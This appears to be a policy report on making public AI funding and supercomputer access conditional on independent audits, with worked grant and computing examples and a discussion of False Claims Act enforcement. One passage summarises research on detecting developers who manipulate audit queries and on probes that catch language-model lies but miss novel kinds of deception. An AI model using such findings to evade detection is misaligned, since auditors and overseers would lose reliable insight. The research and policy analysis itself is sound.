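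The policy bans government funding for seven kinds of outcome and drops the old lists of named pathogens. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks it could prove too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, expects the policy to scare people away from infectious-disease research in general. Researchers can also lose funding for failing to recognise that an experiment has become dangerous, so even honest ones have reason to avoid work that comes near the banned outcomes.

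Work done purely on computers, including using AI to design new biological agents, is mostly exempt unless it involves a country or organisation on a government list of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent.

The order took effect long before the system for reviewing projects existed. Institutions had prepared for an earlier policy due to start on 6 May 2025, but the president ordered its replacement on 5 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. NIH then gave them 12 days in June to search their own research for dangerous projects (Elliott, 2025). The White House science office had 120 days to write the new policy, but by September it had missed the deadline (Reason, 2025). The policy was eventually more than ten months late.

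虎嗅网 reports that 40 projects were paused in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In July 2026, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed that the flagged projects would stay paused until NIH had issued detailed requirements and the national review body existed. The policy set deadlines of 18 October for setting up the body and 17 November for issuing guidance to institutions, though another passage gives agencies until mid-January 2027. The law firm Jones Day (2026) says that stopping such research at privately funded organisations would require further legislation.

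An AI funder could copy the random checks on claimed exemptions. It should have reviewers in place before the condition takes effect, because otherwise recipients suffer from the funder's delay.

### The Eticas proposal

In countries with no AI regulator, a grant agreement may be the only way to require an audit, argue Galdon Clavell and Magaard, writing for the Eticas Foundation, whose sister company sells audits. They estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million a year in funding specifically for AI in international development. If those institutions required audits in their grant terms, the requirement could reach many countries without new laws.

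Their best evidence is the contrast between two of Eticas's own audits. One examined Robot Laura, software that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is likely to deteriorate. Among patients aged 18 to 39 whom the software flagged, the warning was correct for 68% of the men but only 39% of the women. The software was also unusually likely to miss younger women who deteriorated. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the audit and published it in 2021, so hospitals, patients and other developers can read the figures.

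The other is the unreleased audit, finished in March 2020, of the system that scores children for risk. The system's developers reported a score of 0.94 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks people by risk, where 1 is perfect. But the system missed 27% of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. About three in every 1,000 children are separated, and the system flags the highest-scoring 5%. Of 100,000 children, it would therefore flag 5,000, of whom about 219 would be separated, and miss another 81 who would be separated. The system also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, though its developers had left that age group out of the training data.

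Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not know whether anyone acted on this report, and they assume the system is still running. An international funder had prompted the audit and helped the auditors get broad access to the data, but nobody had secured the right to publish, so outsiders could not use the audit.

Two audits are too few to prove that publication leads to better systems, and the paper does not show that Robot Laura's developer fixed the problems. But without publication, outsiders cannot find out whether such problems are fixed.

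Galdon Clavell and Magaard ask funders to make five commitments:

- Require independent evaluation, in proportion to the system's power over people, from design through to use, and pay for it from the project's budget.
- Examine what happens to people in practice, with the help of local experts and the communities affected.
- Add AI risks to the checks that funders already make on applicants and on the results of projects.
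- Secure the right to publish in the contract, before there are any findings to suppress.
- Pay for open tools and data that do not depend on one company's model.

The publication commitment costs the least and is the easiest to enforce. Examining real effects is harder, because someone must collect information about people the system turned away or overlooked. The paper also argues that audits are affordable, since small teams did all of the reviews it describes on modest budgets, but it gives no prices. Thirteen of those reviews, in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, were light-touch assessments that Eticas does not call audits. They still identified cheap fixes, such as removing farmers' identities from data before its release. The developers were willing to make changes, but doing so earned them neither a certificate nor a better chance of funding.

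### A draft condition for a city grant

The draft below combines these ideas in a payment hold, one of several forms a condition can take. The draft is meant for AI that affects decisions about individuals. A funder of powerful general-purpose models would need a different trigger, such as a list of dangerous capabilities, because a model can be dangerous before anyone uses it to make decisions.

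Suppose a national ministry grants the invented city of Harwick $2 million for software that screens benefit applications. Harwick receives 40,000 applications a year. The software belongs to a private supplier and will flag one application in ten for a fraud check, which delays the applicant's benefits by about six weeks. The ministry pays the grant in four instalments of $500,000: on signing, on delivery of the software, at launch and after a year of use.

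> **Which systems.** This condition applies if you use the grant to build, buy or run a system that scores, ranks or flags people, or recommends decisions about them, in benefits, housing, health, education, work or policing. It still applies if a person makes the final decision, or if you later use equipment bought with the grant for such a system. If you think your system is exempt, you must tell us why in writing. We will check one in four of these statements at random.

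In New York, Harwick could have claimed an exemption on the grounds that its caseworkers give the software's flag less weight than their own judgement. This grant condition applies because the software produces a flag, whatever weight caseworkers give it. Its sentence about later uses would have covered the housing department's cameras.

> **When.** An auditor will examine the system before you use it on real applications and again after 12 months of use. You will tell us 30 days before you change the model, the data it uses, the people it covers or its purpose. We will decide within 10 days whether the change needs another audit.

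For the early audit, Harwick could run the software on last year's applications without acting on the results. Only the later audit can show how caseworkers respond to flags on their screens. A list of changes that must be reported is cruder than a general duty to report anything "substantial", but it leaves less to argue about.

> Within 30 days of delivery, we will choose an auditor at random from a list of qualified firms with no ties to you or your supplier. We will pay the auditor from a central fund. The auditor will examine how often the system is wrong, which groups its mistakes affect, how you protect personal data and how your staff use the results. It will send its report to you and to us on the same day, within 60 days of its appointment.

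Random assignment and central payment come from the Gujarat experiment. The list of subjects is meant to keep a funder from unintentionally narrowing an audit. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) describes an audit of Barcelona's public job service that was funded to cover only bias and fairness. The auditors could see privacy risks but did not measure them.

> **Access.** The grantee must give the auditor the system, its data and records of its decisions, and must let the auditor interview staff. The grantee must keep records of the people the system flags and those it does not. Before buying a system, the grantee must get the supplier's written agreement to the same access. The auditor will protect trade secrets and personal data, and will invite evidence from people the system affects. An audit without the necessary access is incomplete.

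In Barcelona, neither the job service nor the auditor could find out how the supplier's software matched candidates to vacancies. The service also had no record of which candidates a search left out, so nobody could tell whether searches were overlooking some groups. A city has the most power over its supplier before it signs the contract, so the grant terms have to require independent review before then.

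> **Publication.** We will publish the report and any reply from you within 60 days of receiving the report, and you may not prevent publication. We will remove only personal data, details of security weaknesses and genuine trade secrets, and will state what kind of information we removed.

Here the ministry makes the redactions, rather than the developer as under the Illinois law. The ministry may also want to hide a failure in its own programme, but a fixed deadline makes a missing report obvious.

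> **Payment and repairs.** We will pay the launch instalment when we receive a complete audit report, whether or not it is favourable. If the auditor finds a serious fault, you have 90 days to repair it, and the auditor then has 30 days to check the repair. You may not use the system on real applications until it passes; if it is already in use, you must suspend it. If it fails the check, we will stop funding the system and may move the remaining money to other work on your benefits service. If we appoint the auditor late, we will pay on time, but you must still wait for the audit before you use the system.

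Harwick gets its money for undergoing the audit, and a bad result delays only the software. This reduces the city's incentive to hide problems, though officials who have promised a launch date will still want a clean report. The ministry's threat to hold back an instalment for new software is also easier to believe, because caseworkers can go on handling applications as before and nobody loses benefits. The last sentence protects the city from the sort of delay that the biological order caused.

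The audit after a year would show whether the software was worth having. Suppose caseworkers find that 600 of the 4,000 flagged applicants, or 15%, were not entitled to benefits, and a random check of 1,000 unflagged applications finds 20 such cases, or 2%. The rate is much higher among flagged applicants, but 2% of the 36,000 unflagged applications is 720 people. The software would have caught about 600 of 1,320 cases, or 45%, while delaying payment to 3,400 people who were entitled to it. Because the 2% comes from a sample, the true share caught could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 58%. Without records and checks of unflagged applications, the city would know only that 15% of flagged applicants were not entitled to benefits.

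> **Appeal.** You may challenge the auditor's facts or our decision within 15 days. Three people from outside this grant programme will decide the appeal within 30 days. Until they decide, we will withhold only the disputed money, and the system must stay out of use.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends that agencies consider a dispute procedure for recipients they penalise. The 2026 biological policy has none, though agencies' guidance may add one. Harwick might use an appeal to argue that the auditor had misread a data field, or that a fault was too small to count as serious. The draft does not define "serious", the word most likely to cause disputes. The ministry could give examples of serious faults in advance, such as wrongly delaying payments to one ethnic group twice as often as to another.

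### Cost and delay for small recipients

The audit fee is easier to deal with than the cost of delay. If the two audits together cost $200,000, they would take 10% of Harwick's grant, but the ministry pays for them from a fund spread over all its awards. The city still has to pay its project team while it waits. Suppose the team costs $40,000 a month. An audit that finds nothing serious takes up to 90 days from delivery, which could cost $120,000 in salaries if the team had nothing else to do. One serious fault would add 120 days for the repair and the second check, bringing the total to seven months and $280,000. An appeal would add up to another 45 days. These figures are upper limits because the team could train caseworkers or prepare data in the meantime, but delay could still cost the city more than the fee would have.

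A city can meet such terms more easily than a charity with three employees. Bateyko and Levy cite testimony to Congress that merely certifying compliance can delay applicants or keep them out of grant competitions. The biological policy may also burden small institutions, since each one that proposes potentially dangerous work needs its own five-member committee.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard propose making the audit proportionate to the system's power over people. This is a better test than the size of the grant, because $50,000 might pay for a year's licence for software that screens every benefit applicant in a city. A charity whose chatbot only tells people when an office is open could fill in a short form instead of having an audit. Stanford's experience suggests that sorting projects this way need not be slow, since its panel had no questions for most of the seed-grant applicants. For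 systems in between, the funder could pay for a light-touch assessment like those Eticas carried out, provided nobody presents it as a full audit.

Recipients that use the same product could also share part of the auditing. If ten cities bought Harwick's software, ten separate pairs of audits would cost $2 million. If one auditor examined the software for $120,000 and each city needed a $60,000 check of its own data and procedures, the total would be $720,000, or $72,000 per city. The local checks would still be necessary. In Barcelona, men and women reached employers' shortlists at almost the same rate overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries the women's rate was 79% of the men's. The job service's own staff chose the search terms and drew up the shortlists, so an audit of the supplier's software alone could have missed the disparity.

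Sharing reduces the bill but not the wait. The funder can shorten the wait by appointing the auditor while the supplier is still building the system, so that the examination starts on the day of delivery. For Harwick, this would save up to 30 of the 90 days. The funder could also promise small recipients a bridging payment to cover salaries during a repair. This would weaken the payment hold a little, but recipients would still be banned from using an unrepaired system, and without the bridging payment a small recipient might not apply at all.

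## Could access to publicly funded computing depend on independent review?

Some funders give researchers supercomputer time instead of cash, and training an AI model takes a lot of that time. The supercomputer's operator controls any unused time, so it can enforce a condition by refusing to run a project's next job. None of the main public programmes in the United States, Britain and Europe appears to require an outside audit of the models that users train. The companies with the most powerful models have little need for public machines, which limits what an audit requirement could achieve.

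### How operators award computing time and take it back

Operators measure time on AI chips in GPU-hours. A project that runs four chips for 24 hours uses 96 GPU-hours, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot. The pilot is the trial version of a program that connects US researchers with computers, data and models supplied by federal agencies and companies.

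A research group applies with a description of its project and an estimate of the computing hours it needs. If reviewers approve, the operator credits the hours to an account and deducts from it each time the group runs a job. A group that runs out must ask for more. Hours also expire, and users of the NAIRR Pilot must finish within 12 months, according to slides it presented in 2026.

A funder may have to sue to recover cash it has paid out. A computing centre cannot recover hours a group has used, but it can freeze the remaining hours the same day. NAIRR users need an account with ACCESS, a federally funded programme that allocates time on research supercomputers. Under ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), the organisations that grant access may "regulate, suspend or terminate" it.

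Some US centres already routinely take back hours from projects that use them too slowly, though not for breaking rules. In one Energy Department programme, a project that had used less than 10% of its award by 1 November 2026 was due to lose a quarter of the remainder, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*. For example, a project that had used 8,000 of 100,000 hours would lose 23,000. The department emails a warning two weeks ahead, and the project can ask for an exemption up to a week before the cut. An operator could treat a missing audit report the same way.

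The threat to withhold computing time is believable because computing centres, unlike many aid donors, can put what they withhold to another use. NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* explains that this Energy Department centre returns unused time to a reserve for other projects, many of which run short during the year.

### What the programmes require now

The NAIRR pilot has mostly screened projects for feasibility. For an early call in 2024, it listed six criteria: fit with the call's theme, readiness, technical feasibility, need for the computers, the team's experience and the estimate of resources. None concerned harm the finished model might do. Each year, users must also accept the ACCESS policy, which bans illegal use and use for financial gain. The lead researcher vouches that nobody on the team falls under federal research-security bans, so that check is largely self-certification.

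The rules may soon change, because the pilot is becoming permanent. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has given the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2026). Under NSF's call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the operations centre must set security requirements for users and, within a year, submit a plan for handling applications and awards. It could propose independent review of risky projects in that plan, although the call does not ask for it.

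Members of Congress have proposed going further, but the latest Senate bill has no audit clause. The *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, which failed, would have required the programme to review applications and audit research for privacy, ethics, civil rights, safety and security. The House's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* kept the audits but dropped civil rights from the list. The Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) would require only research security, meaning protection against foreign interference and theft. The House Science Committee approved the House bill 29 to 0 after adopting a substitute text, so the 2025 wording is no longer a reliable guide to what the House might pass. Both audit clauses left the process to the programme's managers and did not require an outside auditor.

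Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 AI chips. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* sets out the terms on which the government funds the machine. These terms cover the university's work building and running Isambard-AI and expressly exclude other people's research on it. The university and the funder must identify ethical issues and obtain any approval needed before the work starts. The funder will not consider a new application from a grant holder whose final report is overdue. It can also demand accounts checked by an independent professional auditor, who examines spending and has no duty to look at a model.

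The EU's supercomputers belong to a joint programme called EuroHPC. It also runs centres called AI Factories, which offer computing time and technical help to researchers and young companies. The 2024 regulation that created the factories promotes trustworthy AI but does not require an independent audit for access. EuroHPC promises decisions on its smaller awards within days, which would leave no time for an audit. Users must obey the EU's AI Act, but the act exempts models built solely for scientific research.

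California has not yet settled the terms for CalCompute, its planned public cloud. SB 53 requires a consortium to design the cloud and recommend how to choose its users and projects. The consortium's report to the legislature is due by 1 January 2027, although under the law the work depends on funding in the state budget. The consortium could recommend outside review, or it could copy Empire AI, which runs New York's shared university supercomputer and, in its terms, tells researchers to follow the ethical standards of their own institutions.

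### An award released in three parts

Suppose a university group wins 1 million GPU-hours to train a model that designs proteins. Such a model could speed up the search for medicines, and might also help someone design a toxin. The US policy on dangerous biological research mostly exempts work done purely on computers, so the supercomputer's operator may be the only body in a position to ask for a review. It releases the hours in three parts:

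| Hours | What they pay for | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | Preparing data and training small trial versions | The ordinary application |
| 650,000 | The main training run and final adjustments | An independent review of the plan and the trial versions |
| 200,000 | Running the released model for other scientists | An independent review of the finished model |

Before the main run, the reviewer would check which data the group plans to use, especially whether it includes data on viruses that infect people. The reviewer would also test the trial versions for dangerous abilities and measure how quickly those abilities grow as the model gets larger. The group would have to show who can copy the model and state in advance which test results would make it stop training. A reviewer who found a problem could ask the group to change the data while the change was still easy to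 make.

Before release, the reviewer would test the finished model. If the group wanted to publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, the reviewer would also retrain a copy to see how easily a user could remove its safeguards. The reviewer could also check the operator's records of every job the group ran, which a developer that trains on its own machines would control itself. If the group had declared 500,000 hours of training and the records showed 640,000, the reviewer could ask what the group had produced in the other 140,000.

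The operator's leverage shrinks as the group uses its hours. If a GPU-hour costs $2 to rent, the operator is holding back $1.7 million of computing before the main run and $400,000 before release. Suppose the operator pays the reviewer, and the group expects an honest review to cost it $300,000 in repairs and delay, as in the earlier example of a grant. Before the main run, the group would prefer a review if it saw more than an 18% chance of losing the remaining hours by going without one. Before release, the chance would have to exceed 75%.

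Freezing the group's computing hours would not stop it from publishing a model it had already trained. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up about 20 gigabytes, which someone could copy over a fast connection in under three minutes. To prevent this, the operator would have to keep the weights in storage that users cannot export files from without approval, as secure centres for medical records already do.

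The group might also try to avoid review by splitting its main run into several smaller jobs, each continuing from the last. The operator should therefore count the total hours spent on a model and all its earlier versions. It should also extend the 12-month limit by the length of each review. The group would still have to pay salaries during the delay, but other projects could use the chips.

### Which developers a condition would reach

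Illinois's audit mandate starts with developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the top speed of the chips in Isambard-AI, a training run of that size takes 69 million GPU-hours. That is 69 times the award in the example. The time needed depends on the number of chips:

| Computer | AI chips | Time for 10^26 operations, using the whole machine |
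|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | 17 months |
| JUPITER, Germany, EuroHPC's largest | about 24,000 | 4 months |
| A private site the size of xAI's Colossus in 2025 | about 200,000 | 2 weeks |

No public centre would give one project its whole machine for 17 months. The gap has probably widened since 2025. In October 2025, Anthropic agreed with Google to use up to a million of Google's chips, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. That is roughly 200 times the power that Isambard-AI draws, which is about 5 megawatts.

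New US programmes will not close this gap. In August 2026, NSF announced $100 million for up to ten regional computing hubs, an average of at least $10 million each. The money will fund coordination, staff development and training, while states, universities and companies contribute to the computers.

Requiring independent review for access would mainly affect university groups, nonprofits, and young companies in the programmes that admit them. Isambard-AI's terms bar commercial use, while NAIRR may accept some companies and the AI Factories seek them out. The leading developers are more likely to supply these programmes than to use them. According to NSF, NAIRR's pilot has supported more than 800 projects with help from over 25 private partners, including major technology companies. A funder that tried to impose audits on those partners could lose the resources they donate.

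Reaching small developers could still be useful, because the Illinois law largely does not apply to them and a specialised biology model can be dangerous even when trained with a fraction of 10^26 operations. But most publicly supported projects carry no such risk, so an operator that required audits of all 800 would waste most of the auditors' time.

Larger public machines could extend the condition's reach. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a planned system at Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer chips. A project using all of Solstice could reach 10^26 operations within weeks. However, the department is building it with Nvidia and Oracle, and companies that help pay for a machine will expect a say in the terms of access.

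### Land, power and tax relief

Large developers rely on other public support, some of which already carries conditions, though none of the rules described here requires an audit of an AI model. Virginia exempts data centres from sales tax on their equipment, generally if the owner invests at least $150 million and creates 50 jobs. The exemption saved the industry $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than the $1 million maximum penalty for a first violation in Illinois. Under the CHIPS Act, the US Commerce Department can recover a chipmaker's entire subsidy if the company significantly expands production in China within ten years. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator cut power to large new data centres in an emergency.

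An audit condition would be a new proposal in each case, and it would often bind the wrong company, because the owner of a data centre receives the tax relief but a tenant may train the model. The state would have to make owners require the audit in their leases. States also compete for data centres, so a developer could build in a state without the condition.

Such terms can be revoked quickly. President Biden's order of January 2025 offered federal sites for AI data centres and attached security requirements, but President Trump revoked it that July. Audit conditions on partnerships with national laboratories would apply directly to the leading developers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among 24 organisations that signed agreements with the Energy Department in December 2025 to work on AI for science. The department could ask for an independent audit before it gives a partner access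 to government data, but it may not insist, because it also wants the partners' models.

Private cloud companies control far more computing than governments do. They can see how many chips a customer rents and can suspend the customer's account. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that governments use cloud companies to verify customers and help enforce AI rules. The Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that US cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers and report when one trains a powerful model, but it had not finalized the rule when the administration changed a year later. A cloud company could require an audit report in its contracts, though it would risk losing customers to competitors. The largest companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also have a conflict of interest because they develop their own models and have invested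 in developers that rent their machines.

### Giving public computing to auditors

Funders could also let auditors use public computers. METR needed about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and an auditor with access to public computing would not have to ask the organization it was auditing for credits. Isambard-AI's terms already list AI safety research among the machine's purposes and allow the British government's testing body, now called the AI Security Institute, to use it. The failed 2023 bill in Congress would have reserved a significant share of NAIRR's computing for projects on subjects such as safety, privacy and ethics.

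Extra computing helps with some audits much more than others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit. In each, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, and varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was.

One task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, while access to the model's internal calculations reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference in treatment is visible in the model's decisions.

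Another task was to catch a developer that secretly answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe on how well it separated honest from manipulated answers, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe with access only to the model's yes-or-no decisions stayed at about 0.5, regardless of its size or how many queries it made. It improved only when it had access to the score behind each decision and the model's internal calculations.

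The last task was detecting lies by four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no access to the models' internals, and 0.92 with only 100 conversations and access to one internal layer. With 3,000 conversations and that layer, it scored 0.98. With all the data and full access, the probe scored 0.99 on the kind of lie it was trained on but averaged only 0.67 on other kinds, so an auditor with every resource in the study could still miss a new form of deception.

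A funder cannot use these results to decide how many GPU-hours to give an auditor. In the study, "compute" means the size of the probe, and even the largest probe was small enough to train on a laptop. Many audits use most of their compute to run the audited model thousands of times, which the study did not measure. Two of its three tasks also used tiny models built for the experiment.

The study suggests that free computing cannot replace a right of access. If Isambard-AI set aside 2% of its capacity for auditors, they would have about 950,000 GPU-hours a year, worth $1.9 million at $2 an hour, or nearly five times METR's bill. But METR's credits paid for the use of OpenAI's own models, which an outsider cannot load onto a public machine. Goyal and colleagues also report limits that more GPU-hours would not have removed: METR's three investigators had six days, seven agreed questions and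 no means of querying the main model involved.

Public computing would help independent review most when the model is openly published or was trained on the public machine. In the protein example, the operator already stores every version of the model, so it could give the reviewer full access to the model's internals and enough computing time to test them.

### Moving to other computers

A group that dislikes the condition can train its model elsewhere. Renting the 850,000 hours that remain after the trial stage would cost $1.7 million, which few university groups could pay but a well-funded start-up could. Some groups could apply to a foreign programme with looser terms.

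Adapting an existing model is much cheaper. Someone who downloads an openly published biology model and retrains it for 500 GPU-hours would pay about $1,000, so an operator's limit on hours would rarely catch that kind of work. An operator could also ask what a project intends to build, but an applicant who planned to hide something would rent chips instead.

Research funders could close part of the gap by making review a condition of the grant instead of access to a particular machine. A group with a government grant would then need the same review whether it trained on Isambard-AI, a European supercomputer or a rented cloud. Computing centres could also ask applicants whether another centre had suspended them. The grant condition would not cover a group with only private money. If such a group left a public machine to avoid review, the public operator would also have no record of what it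 trained afterwards.

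## Who can enforce the condition if the funding agency does not?

A funding condition gives a second public body a reason to look for missing audits, but the funder may be as short of staff and expertise as the administering agency. Suppose each has a 10% chance of noticing that a recipient has no audit. If those chances are independent, at least one of them will notice 19% of the time, or less often if both rely on the same list or accept the same form. The Federation of American Scientists warns that US agencies may be unequipped to monitor how grant recipients use AI, and that the agencies' audits of recipients typically look for fraud and financial mistakes.

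The agency has adequate legal powers to enforce the condition. It can withhold or end a grant, and the general federal grant rules also let it impose special terms on a recipient it has doubts about. For example, it can reimburse costs instead of advancing money, or forbid the next phase of work until it sees evidence of acceptable performance. It must let the recipient object to a penalty. The rules also give the agency, its inspector general and GAO access to the recipient's records on the grant, so any of them could check an audit report against those records. The agency can use any of these powers only if an official checks whether the recipient has complied. Acting on a missing audit takes little effort, but acting on a bad one takes more because recognising it requires an expert.

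### How a false statement becomes a false claim

The False Claims Act lets people outside the funding agency take legal action against a recipient that lies. Suppose a grant requires an independent audit, and each payment request must include a signed statement that the audit took place. The recipient has had no audit, but its finance director signs the statement and requests payment.

The U.S. Code's *False claims* makes anyone who knowingly presents a false claim for federal money, or uses a false record that is material to one, liable to the government. A record is material if it has a natural tendency to influence payment. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so the director could not escape liability by deliberately not asking about the audit. The government need not prove an intent to defraud. A subcontractor's request for money from a university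 that is spending a federal grant can also count as a claim.

The recipient owes three times the government's damages, plus a penalty for each false claim. By 2025, inflation adjustments had raised that penalty to between about $14,000 and $29,000. A court may reduce the multiple to two if the recipient cooperates fully and reports the violation within 30 days of learning the facts, before the government starts a case and before the recipient knows of any investigation. A company that discovers a forged audit certificate therefore has a reason to report it quickly.

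If a recipient openly admits it has no audit and the funder pays anyway, the Act is of little use because the recipient has made no false statement. The grant terms should therefore require an explicit statement about the audit with every payment request.

Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf in a qui tam suit. Most useful plaintiffs are insiders, such as employees who know that the audit never happened. The insider files the complaint in secret and gives the evidence to the Justice Department, which has at least 60 days to decide whether to take over the case. According to the U.S. Code, the insider receives 15% to 25% of the proceeds if the government joins the case, and 25% to 30% if not. An employer that punishes an employee for trying to stop such fraud must reinstate the employee and pay double the lost wages.

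A private foundation cannot use the Act to protect its own money. About 30 states have similar laws for state funds. Insiders cannot use the federal Act to sue a state, or the many public universities that legally count as part of one. The Act covers claims for "money or property", and a defendant could argue that hours on a public supercomputer are neither.

### A $5 million grant

Suppose the company in the earlier model, which has a $5 million grant, falsely states in each of five payment requests that an auditor has examined its system. It avoids a $200,000 audit fee and an expected $300,000 in repairs and other losses. It then builds working software, as it promised.

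The government would argue that it would have paid nothing without the audit, so its damages are the whole grant. The company would answer that the government received $5 million worth of software and lost only the audit. Before penalties, the two positions lead to very different sums:

| Measure of damages | Loss | Tripled | Insider's share if the government joins | Insider's share if it does not |
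|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grant | $5 million | $15 million | $2.25–3.75 million | $3.75–4.5 million |
| Price of the missing audit | $200,000 | $600,000 | $90,000–150,000 | $150,000–180,000 |

US appeals courts have accepted versions of both the argument that the government should recover everything it paid and the argument that the value of the work it received should be deducted. In 2012 one upheld damages equal to the full payments on an NIH training grant, because Cornell's medical college had not run the programme it described and the government had received nothing of measurable value. In 2010 another ordered a new trial in a case about a contractor's undisclosed conflicts of interest, partly because the trial judge had told the jury to ignore the value of the contractor's work. An AI grant that produces working software looks more like the 2010 case, unless the terms make the audit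 part of what the funder is buying.

Defendants usually settle for about double the damages. If the company in the example expected to pay $10 million, lying would lose it money on average once the chance of having to pay exceeded 5%. Mondaq's *Qui Tam Lawsuits Introduce Uncertainty Over Public Authority* reports that the government joined around 25% of insider suits between 2009 and mid-2020. About 90% of those settled, compared with about 10% of the rest, which implies that roughly 30% of all suits settled. At that rate, insiders would have to sue in about one in six cases to make lying unprofitable. If damages covered only the price of the audit, the Act would hardly deter the company.

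### If officials know and keep paying

In 2016, the U.S. Supreme Court made weak enforcement by the funder a problem for these suits. *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* concerned a teenager who died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic, where unlicensed staff had worked without proper supervision while the clinic billed Medicaid. The justices held that a claim can be false because of what it leaves out, for instance if it describes a service but conceals that the provider broke an important requirement. However, they also set a demanding test for whether a requirement is material, under which calling it a condition of payment is relevant but not decisive.

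SCOTUSblog illustrates the distinction with the case's example of a contractor that uses foreign staplers. The contract may entitle the government to refuse payment, but a court must ask whether officials would refuse if they knew about the staplers. According to the ruling, as quoted on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, the government's full payment of a claim despite actual knowledge of the breach is very strong evidence that the requirement is not material.

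If the agency's grant officer receives an email from the company admitting that there has been no audit, replies "please get to it when you can" and releases the next instalment, an insider's later suit over that instalment would be very hard to win. If the officer never opened the file, the government had no actual knowledge of the missing audit, and its payments would not count against the insider in the same way.

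The insider is still short of evidence if the agency doesn't know about the breach. A good way to prove materiality is to show that the agency regularly refuses to pay over the same breach, but if the agency never checks, there are no refusals to cite. The insider would have to rely on other evidence, such as a funding notice that explains why the audit matters or an email in which a manager worries about losing the grant. The presidential order on dangerous biological research requires grant terms stating that compliance is material. Such a term helps, but it would be much weaker evidence if officials had knowingly overlooked earlier violations.

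### False cybersecurity scores

No known settlement under the Act concerns an AI audit. The closest settlements concern cybersecurity, where defence contractors must meet a federal standard and report their own score for how well they meet it. Defendants have included universities, and people responsible for security started several of the cases.

Two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team sued the university and its research corporation in July 2022. According to the Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*, the government alleged that a laboratory doing sensitive cyber-defence research had no antivirus tools on its computers and networks until December 2021. It also alleged that the university reported a score of 98 for a "fictitious" campus-wide system that did not match any system handling the protected information. The score was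 a condition of winning the contracts.

The government joined the case in February 2024, and the corporation settled for $875,000 in September 2025. The corporation denied the allegations, and no court decided whether they were true. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* describes half of that amount as restitution, and the two insiders received $201,250. Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025) describes the sum as surprisingly small compared with earlier settlements. Penn State had paid $1.25 million in a settlement covering 15 contracts and subcontracts, according to the Department of Justice's *Penn State Agrees to Pay $1.25 Million*.

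MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, admitted that it had reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110 in January 2021. It also admitted that an outside consultant told it in July 2022 that the true score was −142, and that it did not correct the record until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The company paid $4.6 million, of which the insider received $851,000, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The consultant's assessment was accurate, but it did not help the funder because the consultant reported only to the client. An AI auditor that sends its report directly to the funder would avoid this problem.

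The government can also find false scores on its own. LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor, had given itself a perfect 110, but a Defense Department team assessed the same controls and scored them at −170. The Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* mentions no insider who reported the false score. Mondaq's *Not So Perfect* reports that the Navy had paid LOGZONE $682,193 under the contracts and that restitution was $253,572, or 37% of that. The $507,144 was double the restitution, which is a much smaller base than the full value of the contracts.

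The largest cybersecurity settlement so far, $13 million in November 2026, involved the aerospace companies ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026) reports that ILC Astrospace had allegedly posted no score, which should have made it ineligible for Defense Department awards. Officials could have noticed this by checking their own database, but it was the company's former security director who brought the case, and he or she received $2.35 million. By the law firm's count, insiders started 11 of the 17 settled cases.

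The security director also accused an accredited assessment firm that had done work for ILC, but the government did not take up the claim, which was dropped voluntarily. The outcome does not suggest that the firm did anything wrong, but it leaves open how well the Act works against auditors. An auditor that knowingly writes a false report could be liable for causing a false claim, but a careless report is hard to tell from a fraudulent one, and a recipient can truthfully state that it had an audit even if the audit was poor. The Act is therefore much better suited to cases where no audit took place, or where the recipient arranged a sham audit and discussed it in writing.

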